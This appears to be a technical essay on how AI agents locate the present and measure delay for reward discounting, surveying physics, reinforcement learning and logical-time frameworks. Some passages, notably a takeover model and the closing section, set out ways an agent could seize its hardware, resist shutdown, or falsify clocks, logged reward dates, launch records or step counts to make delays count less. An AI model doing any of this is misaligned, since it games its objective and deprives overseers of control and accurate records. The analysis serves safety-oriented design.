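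An agent therefore has to balance the simplicity of its bridge against the simplicity of its physics. Bensinger points out that an arbitrarily complex bridge can justify the belief that the universe is a single apricot, with each atom linked separately to some complex experience. But if the bridge has to be as simple as possible, the agent will conclude that the world consists of objects shaped like its own mental states.

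Bensinger's example is about what the colours represent, but Cai also needs a view about what time they represent. Cai assumes that the latest four colours show the grid as it is now. The same colours would also fit a rule on which they show the grid as it was one tick ago, which would make Cai an Always Behind robot. Cai can't tell which rule is right by watching. If it could act on the grid, it could count the ticks until it saw an effect, but it still wouldn't know how much of that delay passed before the grid changed and how much passed before it saw the change.

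For a discounted objective, this kind of bridge supplies the value of s. Even when that value doesn't affect how plans rank, the agent needs to locate itself in the world's history to work out which rewards it can affect.

Bensinger argues against building in a bridge that the agent can never revise, because designers aren't certain how a machine's internal states relate to the physical world, and the hardware may change. An agent that can't update its bridge will either be unable to reason or reach disastrous conclusions. For the time index, though, allowing updates creates a risk, because false evidence can then mislead the agent about when it is.

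### Timesteps in recent frameworks

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, extend AIXI to agents that form beliefs about whole universes, including their own behaviour. The value of a universe is the same discounted sum that AIXI uses, counted from the first turn after the agent's history, so the agent's present is again the end of that history. A universe here is a probability distribution over one agent's actions and percepts, turn by turn, and other agents appear only through their effects on that sequence. The theory therefore assumes that the bridging problem has been solved, since it starts with a record that already belongs to a particular agent. When several agents interact, they all act simultaneously on each turn, so they share a turn number. Meulemans and colleagues also set aside cases where an agent or its environment modifies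 the agent's policy.

In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) start from the physical side. Their agent is a finite machine simulated within its environment, for example the Game of Life. One cycle of the agent can take several steps of the environment, so only the environment's steps are basic. Every cell on the grid updates at once, which gives the whole grid a single present, something Hartle says our universe lacks. The framework therefore explains how an agent's steps arise from the world's steps, but an agent in our universe could not use it to determine which moment is now.

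### Two copies with different dates

None of these frameworks was designed for the earlier example, in which a program starts on day 0 and again on day 10 and makes one choice for both copies, between a reward of 1 for the early copy and a reward of 2 for the late one, so applying them to it is an inference.

On Hartle's account, two copies can have two different presents, because each has its own newest picture. But this doesn't settle a choice they share. If the copies have identical histories, AIXI's rule puts both at the same step, even though they are ten days apart. Counting from each copy's own start then favours the late reward. Orseau and Ring's weights instead count from a single launch, and with one step per day and a utility that covers both copies, these weights favour the early reward.

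Orseau and Ring don't settle which part of the whole computation is the agent, but they suggest the initial program, the utility and the discount weights as possible answers. If the weights are part of an agent's identity, two copies of the same code that measure delays from different days might be two different agents. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* is a formal theory of how agents can reason about themselves as part of the physical world. Its loss function takes the minimum across the agent's copies, so the copy that does best determines the score. If each copy's delays run from its own start, this rule favours the reward of 2.

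Meulemans and colleagues discuss a case where two identical copies of an AI each choose whether to cooperate with the other. An agent in their framework treats its own choice as evidence of what its copy will choose, and can therefore cooperate. But the copies choose on the same turn, so they never have to agree on which of two dates to count from.

A bridge rule might distinguish the copies if one of them saw a dated newspaper. Until then, the rule fits both equally well, and the agent can only assign probabilities to the two dates, as a later section discusses.

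### An agent restored from a backup

Suppose an operator saves an agent after 400 steps, lets it run until it has taken 900, and then restores the saved version. The accounts disagree about where this leaves it:

| What fixes the present | The agent's present just after the restoration |
|---|---|
| Newest input (Hartle) | The last picture before the save, until the robot takes a new one |
| Length of history (AIXI) | Step 401 |
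| Environment's step (Orseau and Ring) | Step 901 |
| Bridge hypothesis (Bensinger) | Probably step 401 at first, then whatever date best explains the new inputs |

Hartle's robot gets an up-to-date present as soon as it takes another picture, but its record of the past is still wrong. The new picture and the last one before the save sit in neighbouring registers, which the robot is designed to treat as one interval apart. If its background model calculates speeds by comparing pictures, everything that moved during the missing 500 steps will seem to have jumped.

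How much a wrong step number affects AIXI depends on its objective. The version described earlier maximises total reward up to a final step m. If m is 1,000, the restored agent plans for another 600 steps, although only 100 remain by the operator's count. An operator who restored the same backup each time the agent's own history reached 900 steps could keep it from ever reaching the final step. If the objective instead has exponential weights and no final step, the wrong step number doesn't change how the agent ranks its plans.

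In Orseau and Ring's formula, the restored program is the environment's next state, and it gets the weight for step 901. The utility can also depend on the whole sequence, including the 500 steps the restored agent doesn't remember. Whoever calculates V therefore has the correct date and the full history, which the restored agent lacks.

### One computation on many machines

According to Hartle, two robots can share a present if their surroundings change little in the interval between pictures, they move relative to each other at far below the speed of light, and light can travel between them in much less than one interval. One robot can then describe its newest picture to the other, which can check the description against its own.

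The last condition limits how widely a computation can be spread, especially if it takes new inputs often. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a program takes a new input every millisecond, machines in the same building can share a present in Hartle's sense, but machines on different continents can't. Real networks are slower than light, so the practical limits are tighter.

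When the conditions fail, a common present has to be a convention. Hartle imagines a newsreader in a galactic empire who wants to cover the last 24 hours. News from a planet 60,000 light years away may count as less than a day old in one frame of reference and 60,000 years old in another. GPS satellites have a similar problem on a smaller scale, because the system needs to locate things to within a few metres, and light takes much less time to cross that distance than to travel between satellites. The system therefore corrects each satellite's clock so that it broadcasts the time of a clock at about sea level on Earth.

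An AI agent running in several data centres would need a convention too, although Hartle does not discuss this case. If its present is the end of its history, some component has to merge the inputs from every machine into a single order, and two inputs that arrive at almost the same time could be put in either order. If its present is a clock reading, the machines have to synchronise their clocks. Either way, the whole agent's present depends on one service, and anyone who controls that service can shift the agent's present.

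## Steps, seconds and other measures of elapsed time

Even when an agent's present is settled, its objective must specify how to measure the delay before each reward. With exponential weights, an error in this measurement matters more than an error in the starting point, because it has the same effect as changing γ. If the count runs at c times the intended speed, a delay of d units gets the weight γᶜᵈ, as if the discount factor were γᶜ. At γ = 0.9, counting at double speed makes the effective discount factor 0.81, and counting at half speed makes it about 0.95.

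### Five ways to count

In the standard model, the unit of time is one agent step. A reward ten steps away arrives after ten more exchanges between agent and environment, whether those take a second or a week.

Computation cycles measure the work done inside a step. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian describe an environment that advances at every time step, while the agent's machine can execute only a finite number of instructions per step. If the program hasn't reached a decision by the end of a step, the machine does nothing or repeats its last action. Its actions may therefore respond to things it observed many steps earlier. For a language model, a natural unit of computation is the token, which is a word or piece of a word. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) contrasts token time with wall-clock time. A user who types slowly while thinking may take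 a long time to produce a few tokens, but can paste in a long passage of many tokens in a moment.

A hardware clock counts the oscillations of a physical component, such as a crystal on a circuit board. Under this measure, "ten seconds later" means the clock's reading has risen by ten seconds. Calendar time relies on public clocks outside the agent, so "ten days later" means the date ten days on, whatever has happened to the agent in between.

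Physicists also use proper time, which is the time an ideal clock would show if it travelled with the agent. A hardware clock on the agent's machine approximates it, but resetting that clock changes only the reading. Proper time differs from calendar time when the agent moves very fast or sits in a different gravitational field, as GPS satellites do. Proper time is measured along a single path, but an agent that runs in several data centres has several paths. If an agent is sent between planets as a radio signal, no proper time passes during the journey.

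### Actions of unequal length

Real actions take different amounts of time, so researchers in reinforcement learning have had to decide how to discount across them. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, introduced options, which are courses of action such as opening a door or going to lunch. An agent that chooses among options faces a semi-Markov decision process, a version of the standard model in which actions can last for varying lengths of time. If an option lasts k basic steps, its value is the expected value of

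r + γᵏV(s′)

where r is the discounted reward collected along the way, s′ is the state in which the option ends, and V(s′) is the value of carrying on from there. An agent that decides once to walk ten paces to a doorway therefore discounts what lies beyond it by 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35, just like an agent that decides on each pace separately.

When the length of an option is uncertain, the formula averages γᵏ over the possible lengths. If an option is equally likely to take two steps or ten, its average weight at γ = 0.9 is 0.58. An option that always takes six steps has the same average length but a weight of 0.53. So an exponential discounter prefers an uncertain delay to a certain one with the same average.

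Options can also have a time limit. The current state may not reveal how long an option has been running, so the agent has to keep track of this. Sutton and colleagues allow for this by letting an option's stopping rule depend on everything that has happened since the option began.

An objective can also discount by decision instead of by basic step. In *Novel RL Approach for Efficient Elevator Group Control Systems*, Vaartjes and Francois-Lavet (2025) trained an agent to control six simulated lifts in a fifteen-floor university building. The simulation updates every tenth of a second, but the agent makes a decision only when someone calls a lift. The paper compares two discounting schemes. One discounts at every update. The other adds up the rewards between two decisions without discounting them, then applies γ once, however long the gap was.

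Discounting once per decision worked better. During the day, calls can arrive within one tick of each other, but at night tens of thousands of ticks may separate them. Even at γ = 0.999 per tick, a gap of 10,000 ticks, or about 17 minutes, reduces the value of the next state to less than a twenty-thousandth of its undiscounted value. Vaartjes and Francois-Lavet found that such drops made learning very unstable.

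This is a good reason to choose a measure for training, but it doesn't show that the building's owners care about delay in that way. The winning scheme discounts per decision, so the same minute of delay counts for more when the building is busy. At γ = 0.99, a minute with 20 calls reduces a reward's weight to 0.82, while a minute with one call reduces it only to 0.99.

### Discounting by the second

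The second is the obvious unit for robots. In *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning*, De Asis and Sutton (2024) point out that physical systems keep changing while an agent decides. De Asis and Sutton set γ per second and raise it to the power of each step's length in seconds. At γ = 0.5 per second, a robot that takes a reading every 30 milliseconds has a discount factor of about 0.98 per step. If an engineer doubled the number of readings and left the 0.98 unchanged, the discount factor per second would fall from 0.5 to 0.25. *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) scales γ in the same way so that shorter steps don't make an agent more short-sighted.

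De Asis and Sutton also argue that discounting should begin sooner. The usual formula gives the next reward its full weight, however long the step takes. Their version discounts that reward too, by the length of the step that produced it. The two formulas rank plans identically when all steps are the same length, but can rank them differently otherwise. Suppose γ is 0.5 per second and an agent can get a one-off reward of 10 from an action that takes one second, or 12 from an action that takes three. Under the usual formula, these rewards are worth 10 and 12, so the agent chooses the slow action. Under De Asis and Sutton's, they are worth 5 and 1.5, so the agent chooses the fast one.

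De Asis and Sutton simulated a small motor with irregular time steps, where one step in a hundred lasted about a second to imitate a communication failure. After tuning both formulas, they found that their version never did worse than the usual one and sometimes did much better.

### Timed reward machines

In *About Time* (Roy, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025), the agent chooses how long to wait before each action, and the action itself then takes one unit of time. A timed reward machine, a set of rules that includes clocks, determines the rewards. It can therefore reward a taxi for collecting a passenger before a deadline or for driving slowly.

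In a worked example from Roy and colleagues, an agent must reach two places in order, for rewards of 5 and 10. Waiting carries a penalty that depends on the state. The example compares two trajectories with the same actions and the same total time of six units. They differ only in whether the agent spends one unit of waiting in a good state, where the penalty is 1, or in a bad state, where it is 4. The table gives the total return at γ = 0.9. The top two rows use the paper's formulas, and the other two apply different treatments of delay to the same example.

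| Treatment of delay | Agent waits in the good state | Agent waits in the bad state |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time, whole units | 6.38 | 5.14 |
| Elapsed time, continuous | 6.61 | 5.46 |
| One discount per decision | 8.20 | 5.86 |
| Elapsed time, with each action's reward discounted until the action ends | 4.43 | 2.54 |

Waiting in the good state is always better, by about 1.1 to 2.3. The difference between the top row and the bottom row comes from the convention that De Asis and Sutton criticise. Roy and colleagues follow a standard formula that discounts an action's reward according to the time when the agent chooses both the action and the wait before it. Both trajectories reach the final goal at time 6, but the agent that waits in the bad state makes its last decision at time 4 and the other makes it at time 5, so the final reward of 10 counts as 6.56 for the first and 5.90 for the second.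 Under this formula, waiting before an action never reduces the weight of that action's own reward. The agent in this example still has a reason to hurry, because waiting is itself penalised.

The precision of the clock can also matter. In another example from the same paper, the agent does well only if it waits for more than zero but less than one unit. Waiting for 0.1 units gives a return of 11.13. With a clock that counts only whole units, the agent must wait for either zero or one, which gives −3.7 or −4.1. With a continuous clock, there is no best plan, because ever shorter waits bring the return closer to 11.3 without reaching it.

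### Suspension, speed-up and travel

The five measures usually agree closely enough that nobody needs to choose between them. Three unusual cases separate them. Suppose an agent has a discount factor of 0.9 per year and normally runs at a steady rate, so that a year corresponds to a fixed number of steps and cycles. It will receive a reward at the end of each of these periods:

- An operator suspends the agent for a century.
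- Engineers run it at ten times its normal speed for one calendar year, and it takes ten times as many steps.
- It makes a return trip at 0.8 of the speed of light, which takes 10 years at home and 6 years on board.

The table shows how much weight the reward has at the start of each period.

| Measure | Suspension | Speed-up | Travel | What can change the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent steps | 1 | 0.35 | 0.53 | How often agent and environment interact |
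| Computation cycles | 1 | 0.35 | 0.53 | Processor speed and the agent's share of it |
| Hardware clock | 0.00003 if it keeps running, 1 if it stops | 0.9 | 0.53 | Power cuts, drift and resets |
| Calendar time | 0.00003 | 0.9 | 0.35 | Errors in the date that the agent receives |
| Proper time | 0.00003 | 0.9 | 0.53 | Motion and gravity |

An agent might influence several of the things in the last column on purpose, which a later section discusses.

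Suspension produces the largest disagreement. An agent that counts steps treats the reward as immediate, while discounting by calendar time reduces its value to about one part in 38,000. Language models face a milder version of this whenever they wait for a user. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* describes a model on standby as isolated from time. When the next message arrives, the model can estimate the gap only from the message's length or from any times mentioned in it. AI agents that ignore the time between turns are known to rely on stale information or repeat tool calls unnecessarily. To address this, *ChronoState* (2026) gives a language model the elapsed wall-clock time as a separate hidden input. Knowing the elapsed time doesn't make a model discount by it, but an objective that uses calendar time needs a similar input.

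A hardware speed-up matters most to anyone who uses a discount as a safety limit. Suppose the hardware becomes ten times faster. If the discount counts steps, the agent now discounts one calendar year as heavily as it used to discount ten, so the limit doesn't fix the date by which it must finish. If the discount counts calendar time, the agent looks just as many days ahead but can do ten times as much in them, so the limit doesn't restrict how much it can think and do. For example, an agent with a ten-day horizon that takes 100 steps a day can take 1,000 steps within its horizon before the speed-up and 10,000 after it.

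Counting steps and counting cycles give different weights if the agent has to wait for the outside world. Suppose it gets one observation a day and uses the faster processor only to think for longer about each one. It then takes the normal number of steps in the year, so the reward has a weight of 0.9 by steps and 0.35 by cycles. Russell and Subramanian note that running a machine k times faster is like slowing down the whole environment by a factor of k. In ordinary complexity theory, letting the program run k times longer would be equivalent to using the faster machine, but it isn't when the value of a result depends on when it arrives.

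### Krugman's interstellar merchant

Space travel shows that elapsed time may not have a single correct value, although an AI agent is unlikely to face this problem at present. In *The Theory of Interstellar Trade*, Krugman (2010) considers how economists should choose between two clocks that are both correct. He wrote the article as a joke in 1978 but insists that the analysis makes sense.

A merchant from the planet Trantor sends goods to Earth, exchanges them there and brings the proceeds home. The voyage takes less time on the ship than on the planets, by a factor of √(1 − v²/c²), where v is the ship's speed and c is the speed of light. At 0.8 of light speed, this factor is 0.6, so a voyage that takes 10 years on Trantor takes 6 on board. Suppose the merchant spends 100 credits on this voyage and earns 150. In a bank paying 5 per cent a year, the 100 credits would grow to 134 over the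 ship's 6 years, which makes the voyage look profitable, but to 163 over Trantor's 10 years, which makes it look like a mistake.

Krugman argues that the planet's clock is the right one, because the merchant could have bought a bond on Trantor instead, and the value of that bond when the ship returns doesn't depend on how much time has passed on board. His First Fundamental Theorem of Interstellar Trade is that when two planets share a frame of reference, traders should calculate interest with clocks in that frame.

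Krugman argues that even if a merchant settles on Earth and never comes back to collect on the bond, he can sell it to someone who is about to travel from Earth to Trantor. The buyer will pay a price that reflects what the bond will be worth on arrival. The argument requires only that there be traffic in both directions.

Marginal Revolution's *The theory of interstellar trade* (2008) looks at the traveller's impatience instead. Someone could leave a penny in a savings account, take a very fast flight and come home a billionaire, having barely aged. The post suggests that people can therefore lower their time preference by buying fuel. For example, a person who discounts by a factor of 0.9 for each year they live through needs interest of 11.1 per cent a year to be willing to wait for their money at home, but only 6.5 per cent if they spend the ten years on the ship.

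These positions are compatible because they concern different kinds of discount. Krugman can identify the right clock because interest represents the return forgone by not investing on Trantor, which accumulates in Trantor time. By the same reasoning, a discount that represents a risk should follow whatever process causes the risk. If a discount represents only impatience, or an engineer chose it for convenience, no such process determines the clock, so the designers have to specify one. Krugman doesn't extend his argument to these other discounts, and he doesn't work out the case of planets in fast relative motion.

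### The discount as a chance of survival

A designer can avoid choosing a measure by treating the discount as a risk, as Murphy does, and removing it from the objective. The agent then maximises its expected total reward, and each future reward counts in proportion to the chance that the agent will still be there to receive it. If that chance falls by a tenth each year, the agent behaves as if it had a discount factor of 0.9 per year.

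One of Russell and Subramanian's examples fits this description, though they don't present their work as a theory of discounting. A machine in a mail-sorting office reads the zip code on each letter and has to choose a bin before the next letter arrives. If letters arrive at random, nine seconds apart on average, the chance of having another t seconds is e^(−t/9), which is exponential discounting with a factor of about 0.895 per second. Other arrival patterns give other curves. For example, if the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds, the chance falls in a straight line.

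The sorting machine doesn't need a clock, because a signal announces the next letter and the machine then acts on its best reading so far. Its designer would still normally use the pattern of arrivals to choose which reading methods it tries and in what order. Russell and Subramanian also construct a program that doesn't depend on the pattern. It runs through methods suited to deadlines of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, and so on, until the signal comes. In their worked example, this program does better than the best program for a particular pattern, but only on a machine four times as fast.

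On the survival reading, the three test cases become questions of fact. A century of suspension reduces the reward's weight to 0.00003 if the agent faces the same yearly risk in storage, but the weight could stay close to 1 in a very safe archive. Running ten times faster raises the yearly risk if each step carries its own risk of a fatal error, but not if the danger comes from outside. Stopping a clock no longer helps the agent, because the danger continues.

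But the agent may be able to change the danger itself. In Saklakov's model of takeover, which treats γ as fixed, an agent with γ = 0.9 cooperates because the discount makes takeover unattractive. If that discount represents a one-in-ten risk of breakdown at each step, and the agent could reduce the risk to one in a hundred by controlling its own hardware, then the risk becomes a reason to seize control. Doing so would be worth 99r before costs, against about 9r for cooperating.

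### Rewards with a limited total

Legg and Hutter avoid the discount by limiting the total reward to 1. They describe the rewards as already accounting for the preference about timing. In one of their examples, the agent earns 2⁻ᵏ in cycle k if its action differs from its previous one. After ten cycles, less than a thousandth of the possible total remains, so the agent has good reason to hurry even though its objective is an undiscounted sum.

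The environment has to count the cycles, though the agent doesn't. This isn't a problem in the theory, where the environment is a mathematical function, but in practice someone would have to build a device that stores k and gives the right reward. If the device restarted at k = 1, the rewards would return to their original size, and the total could exceed 1. So the time index would still depend on a physical counter, now in the reward device instead of the agent.

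Limiting the total reward doesn't make an agent short-sighted either. An environment that gives no reward for a million cycles and then gives a reward of 1 also satisfies the condition, and the agent would value that reward in full. For the company whose AI agent might spend a year preparing to resist being switched off, the limit would help only if the rewards also shrank over time.

Legg and Hutter also mention replacing γⁱ with 1/i², where i is the number of the cycle. An agent with these weights looks ahead in proportion to its age. At cycle 100, about half of the remaining weight lies in the next 100 cycles, and at cycle 1,000, about half lies in the next 1,000. Legg and Hutter find this attractive because nobody has to choose a time scale.

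These weights also have the opposite weakness to exponential ones, although Legg and Hutter don't discuss faulty clocks. If a clock has always run ten times too fast, every weight is a hundred times too small, and plans keep their ranking. But an error in the agent's age can change the ranking. An agent restored from cycle 1,000 to cycle 400 would plan as a younger agent does and give less weight to the distant future. A clock that changes speed partway through the agent's life also distorts the relative weights. With an accurate clock, a reward at cycle 200 gets 2.25 times the weight of a reward at cycle 300. If the clock slows to a tenth of its speed at cycle 100, it will read 110 and 120 at those cycles, and the ratio falls to 1.19.

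## Logical time

All the measures described so far rely on a physical process that someone could stop, speed up or reset. Logical time seems to avoid this problem because it orders facts by when a reasoner works them out, and no agent can change which mathematical facts follow from which. Decision theorists use the idea to describe agents that predict each other's reasoning. To be useful for discounting, logical time would also have to define a distance between facts that the agent could not alter.

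### A market in mathematical claims

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives a precise model of a reasoner that learns mathematics gradually. It starts with two reasons why someone might not know what a computer will print. They may not have seen the input, or they may know the program and the input but not have had time to work out the answer, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even. Ordinary probability theory can't represent the second kind of uncertainty, because it requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. If the digit is a 7, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies that it is, so a reasoner that follows this rule must be as sure of the digit as of the sum.

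The model is a market with one share for each mathematical sentence. A share is worth $1 if its sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents on day n represents a probability of 30 per cent. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover publishes results. In the standard example, by day n it has published every theorem that has a proof of at most n characters from the usual axioms of arithmetic. The market is a logical inductor if no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited loss. A strategy is efficient if the time needed to calculate its trades for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can produce such prices.

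Suppose the shortest proof of the value of a certain digit of π is just under 1,000 characters long. On day 10, the inductor can't predict the digit, so the ten shares for "it is 0", "it is 1" and so on cost about 10 cents each. By day 1,000, the proof has appeared, and the share for the correct digit costs nearly a dollar and the others almost nothing. The digit was the same all along, but for this inductor it comes much later in logical time than 1 + 1 = 2. The day numbers are only illustrative, because the theorems about logical inductors describe the long run and don't establish how soon prices become accurate.

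Prices can also become accurate well before a proof appears. Imagine a program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although this general fact can't be proved from the axioms. The prover has to check each input separately, which might take 1 day for the first input, 10 for the second and 100 for the third. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the inductor eventually learns the pattern, and from then on it is confident about the nth input by day n. A fact can therefore have two logical dates, the day the reasoner becomes confident of it and the day the proof arrives.

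Other facts have no date because the axioms leave them undecided. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that a market that paid out only on proof would measure provability instead of truth. Logical inductors avoid this by valuing shares under every combination of truth values that the prover hasn't yet ruled out. The price of an undecidable sentence then settles between $0 and $1.

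### Games between predictors

The term "logical time" comes from informal discussions of decision theory. *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (Demski, 2018) presents it as an aid to intuition that shouldn't be taken too seriously. One example is a chess player who considers moving a bishop, imagines the consequences, sees a loss and chooses another move. The imagined game never takes place, but the real game depends on it, so the real game is logically later.

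An agent that predicts another tries to be logically later than the agent it predicts, and two agents that predict each other compete to be later. But Demski notes that an agent in a sense wants to be earlier in games like chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. If one driver has settled on going straight and the other predicts this, the other is left to swerve.

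The post's title refers to games that people play only once, such as the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. If players meet repeatedly, they can cooperate by copying each other's last move. Demski argues that players who meet once can do something similar, because each can examine simpler versions of the game, including the same game between players who have had less time to think, and treat them as earlier rounds. This doesn't guarantee a good result, since almost any outcome is possible in repeated games, including near-constant betrayal.

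Demski also describes a toy model in which a fact's logical date is the length of its proof. A predictor with stronger axioms than an agent may find a short proof of what the agent will do, which makes the prediction logically earlier than the decision. The agent can't find this connection with its weaker axioms, so it treats the prediction as fixed, even though it would do better by acting as if it controlled the prediction. A fact's logical date therefore depends on the axioms used to prove it.

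### Deriving an order from factors

*Saving Time* (Garrabrant, 2021), an essay written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), treats time as the order of causes and effects and focuses on how logical time seems to run in loops. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor puts a large prize in a closed box only if it expects the player to refuse a smaller prize in an open one. The prediction physically comes before the choice, but in another sense the choice comes first, because the prediction depends on how the player reasons.

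Programs that read each other's code give a more direct example. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* explains that when game theorists call two choices simultaneous, they mean that neither player knows the other's choice, even if one player chooses first. Two programs that each cooperate if they can prove the other will cooperate form a loop, because each one's cooperation seems to cause the other's. Garrabrant hopes to remove such loops by separating a rough model of an event from the event itself. In Newcomb's problem, a model of the choice would come before the box is filled, and the physical choice would come after.

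Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, gives a formal definition of time that allows for this. It starts with a finite set of possible worlds and treats each variable as a way of dividing them into groups. A factorization is a list of variables, called factors, such that choosing one value for each factor always picks out exactly one world. The history of a variable X, written h(X), is the smallest set of factors that is enough to work out X. Then

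X is before Y if h(X) ⊆ h(Y), and strictly before Y if h(Y) also contains at least one further factor.

Consider the four worlds 00, 01, 10 and 11. Let A be the first bit, B the second bit, and M whether the two match. There are exactly four factorizations:

| Factors | h(A) | h(B) | Order of the two bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and M | A | A and M | A strictly before B |
| B and M | B and M | B | B strictly before A |
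| A and B | A | B | Neither before the other |
| One factor with four values | That factor | That factor | Each before the other, neither strictly |

In the top row, someone who knows A and M can work out B, so the second bit behaves like a copy that sometimes goes wrong.

Probabilities can show which order is right. Suppose the first bit, A, is 1 in 30 per cent of cases, and the second bit, B, copies it correctly 90 per cent of the time. Let M be whether the two bits match. They match 90 per cent of the time whatever A is, but they match in 79 per cent of cases where B is 1 and 95 per cent where B is 0. Garrabrant proves that if M is independent of A and can take both values, A is strictly before B in every model that fits.

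The method fails in more symmetrical cases. If the first bit is 1 exactly half the time, M is independent of both bits. The same proof would then put each strictly before the other, so no model fits. A logical inductor's prices have a similar problem. If the inductor can't predict whether either of two digits of π is even, it gives all four combinations a probability of about a quarter. Garrabrant considers this uniform distribution a major obstacle to deriving a logical order from such prices, and describes the approach as "still far from ready".

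### The size of a unit

None of these works proposes discounting rewards by logical time, and apparently no other published work does either. Some game theorists discount a player's payoff by the number of steps its program runs, but that counts computation cycles, a physical measure. The assessment below is therefore an inference.

Finite factored sets order variables but don't define distances between them, so they don't supply the number k that a discount γᵏ needs. Counting the factors in each history would give a number, but that number would depend on how someone described the world. For example, replacing one four-valued factor with two two-valued ones would add 1 to the count for anything that depends on the whole factor. The order also leaves some pairs of variables unranked, as in the third row of the table, so two rewards might have no order.

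Logical induction does number its days, but the numbering is largely arbitrary. Garrabrant and colleagues note that the choice of day on which to check a prediction doesn't really matter, up to a polynomial change such as squaring. Suppose we keep only the prices from days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and renumber them 1, 2, 3, 4. The result is still a logical inductor for a prover on the same shortened schedule, because anyone who could exploit it could exploit the original by trading only on those days. But the renumbering can reverse a discounter's preferences. Let γ be 0.99 per day, and compare a reward of 1 on the original day 100 with a reward of 2 on the original day 400:

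| Numbering | Reward of 1 | Reward of 2 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original days 100 and 400 | 0.37 | 0.04 | Reward of 1 |
| New days 10 and 20 | 0.90 | 1.64 | Reward of 2 |

Proof length has the same problem. If a theorem takes 1,000 characters to prove from one set of axioms and 50 from a stronger set, a discount of 0.99 per character gives it a weight of about 0.00004 under the first set and 0.6 under the second.

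### Whether agents share an order

Two agents can also disagree about the order itself. One might calculate a digit of π and then factorise a large number, while the other does the factorisation first. A third might look up both answers. A commenter on Demski's post asks when agents would have an incentive to use compatible notions of logical time, and the post does not answer this.

Loops would make a shared discount impossible. Suppose two programs cooperate because each proves that the other will, and we count each one's cooperation as one unit later than the other's. Going around the loop, each event is two units later than itself, so its weight must equal γ² times itself. If the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, the weight must be zero.

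Logical time puts two copies with identical histories at the same point, as AIXI's step count does. But it also moves backward when an operator restores a backup, because the agent loses whatever it has worked out since that backup.

### Rewards outside mathematics

Most rewards are physical events, such as payments, which an arithmetic prover will never publish. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that the market could include claims about the bits in a webcam image alongside mathematical sentences. A reward's logical date could then be the day when the relevant bits enter the record. The camera would act as the clock, because the delay would depend on when it sent the image.

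The date could instead be the day the agent becomes confident that the reward will arrive. An agent could then bring a reward forward by predicting it. A payment due in ten years would have no delay if the agent were already sure of it. If the AI agent in the opening example worked out today that its year of preparation would succeed, as it might, the benefits would count in full. This discount would penalise rewards that are hard to predict, even if they were due tomorrow, and would not discourage patient plans with predictable results.

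### An agent that decides what to think about

The algorithm in *Logical Induction* can't manipulate its own schedule because it doesn't choose what to think about. Garrabrant and colleagues regard this as a limitation, since a practical reasoner should focus on the questions that matter to its decisions. But an agent that could choose what to think about could also control any discount that depends on when it works things out.

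Suppose an agent discounts by γ = 0.9 for each new fact and has 20 questions to answer, including whether a certain reward will arrive. If the reward is dated to when the agent answers that question, its weight is 0.9 if the agent answers it first and 0.12 if the agent answers it last. The agent could also give the other 19 questions to another program and read a one-line summary of the results, which might count as a single fact.

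If the count runs until the reward physically arrives, the agent can avoid most of the discounting by not thinking. If it works out one fact a day as usual, a reward a year away has almost no weight, as in the opening example. If it works out only the ten facts it needs for its plan and then stops thinking for the rest of the year, the weight is 0.35. A simple script could wake it at the right moment.

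Even without a plan to deceive, such an agent would be reluctant to think carefully. Each new fact it learns reduces the weight of all later rewards by a tenth, so a fact is worth learning only if it raises their expected value by more than 11 per cent. Checking a plan for rare side effects would often raise it by less than that.

Designers could fix the order in advance, for instance by listing theorems by the length of their shortest proof from agreed axioms, so that no action by the agent could change a theorem's place. But the list doesn't indicate which place corresponds to the present. A machine would have to work through the list and report how far it had got, and an agent with access to that machine could slow it down or change its report.

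## How an agent could change the time its objective counts

A discounting agent can raise the value of a future reward by making it arrive sooner, which is usually what its designers want. If the agent can also affect how its objective measures delay, it can make the wait count for less without shortening it. Suppose a reward of 10 is due in 20 days, and the objective multiplies its value by 0.9 for each tick of a clock that ticks once a day. The reward is worth 10 × 0.9²⁰, or about 1.2. If the agent slowed the clock so that it ticked only twice in those 20 days, the reward would be worth 8.1.

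### Five things an agent could change

An agent can cut the count from 20 to 2 in several ways, including slowing the clock. The table groups them by what the agent changes. This grouping is inferred from the measures of time described earlier and is not an established classification.

| What changes | How 20 becomes 2 |
|---|---|
| Clock reading | The agent makes the clock run at a tenth of its proper speed |
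| Timed interval | It gets the reward logged on day 2, although the reward arrives on day 20 |
| The agent's own running | It sleeps for 18 of the 20 days, and its objective counts agent steps |
| Definition of a step | It packs 20 actions into two scripts, each of which counts as one step |
| Origin | Its objective counts from its launch, and it changes the recorded launch date from day 0 to day 18 |

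Anyone with a second clock can catch a slowed clock, because its readings will be wrong. A change to the interval being timed is harder to spot because the clock stays accurate. A delay is measured from one event to another, and the agent may have some influence over which events are used. Similarly, a salesperson can make a January order count toward the previous year by booking it in December, without changing the calendar.

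Pausing doesn't make any record false either, because an agent that sleeps for 18 days does take fewer steps. If the objective counts calendar days instead, the agent gains by running faster rather than by sleeping. Suppose a job takes 100 steps and earns a reward of 10 at the end. At ten steps a day, the job takes ten days and the reward is worth 3.5 at the start. At 100 steps a day, it takes one day and the reward is worth 9, so the agent would give up as much as 5.5 for the faster processor. The same agent could therefore want to sleep through every wait if its objective counts steps, and to run as fast as possible if it counts days.

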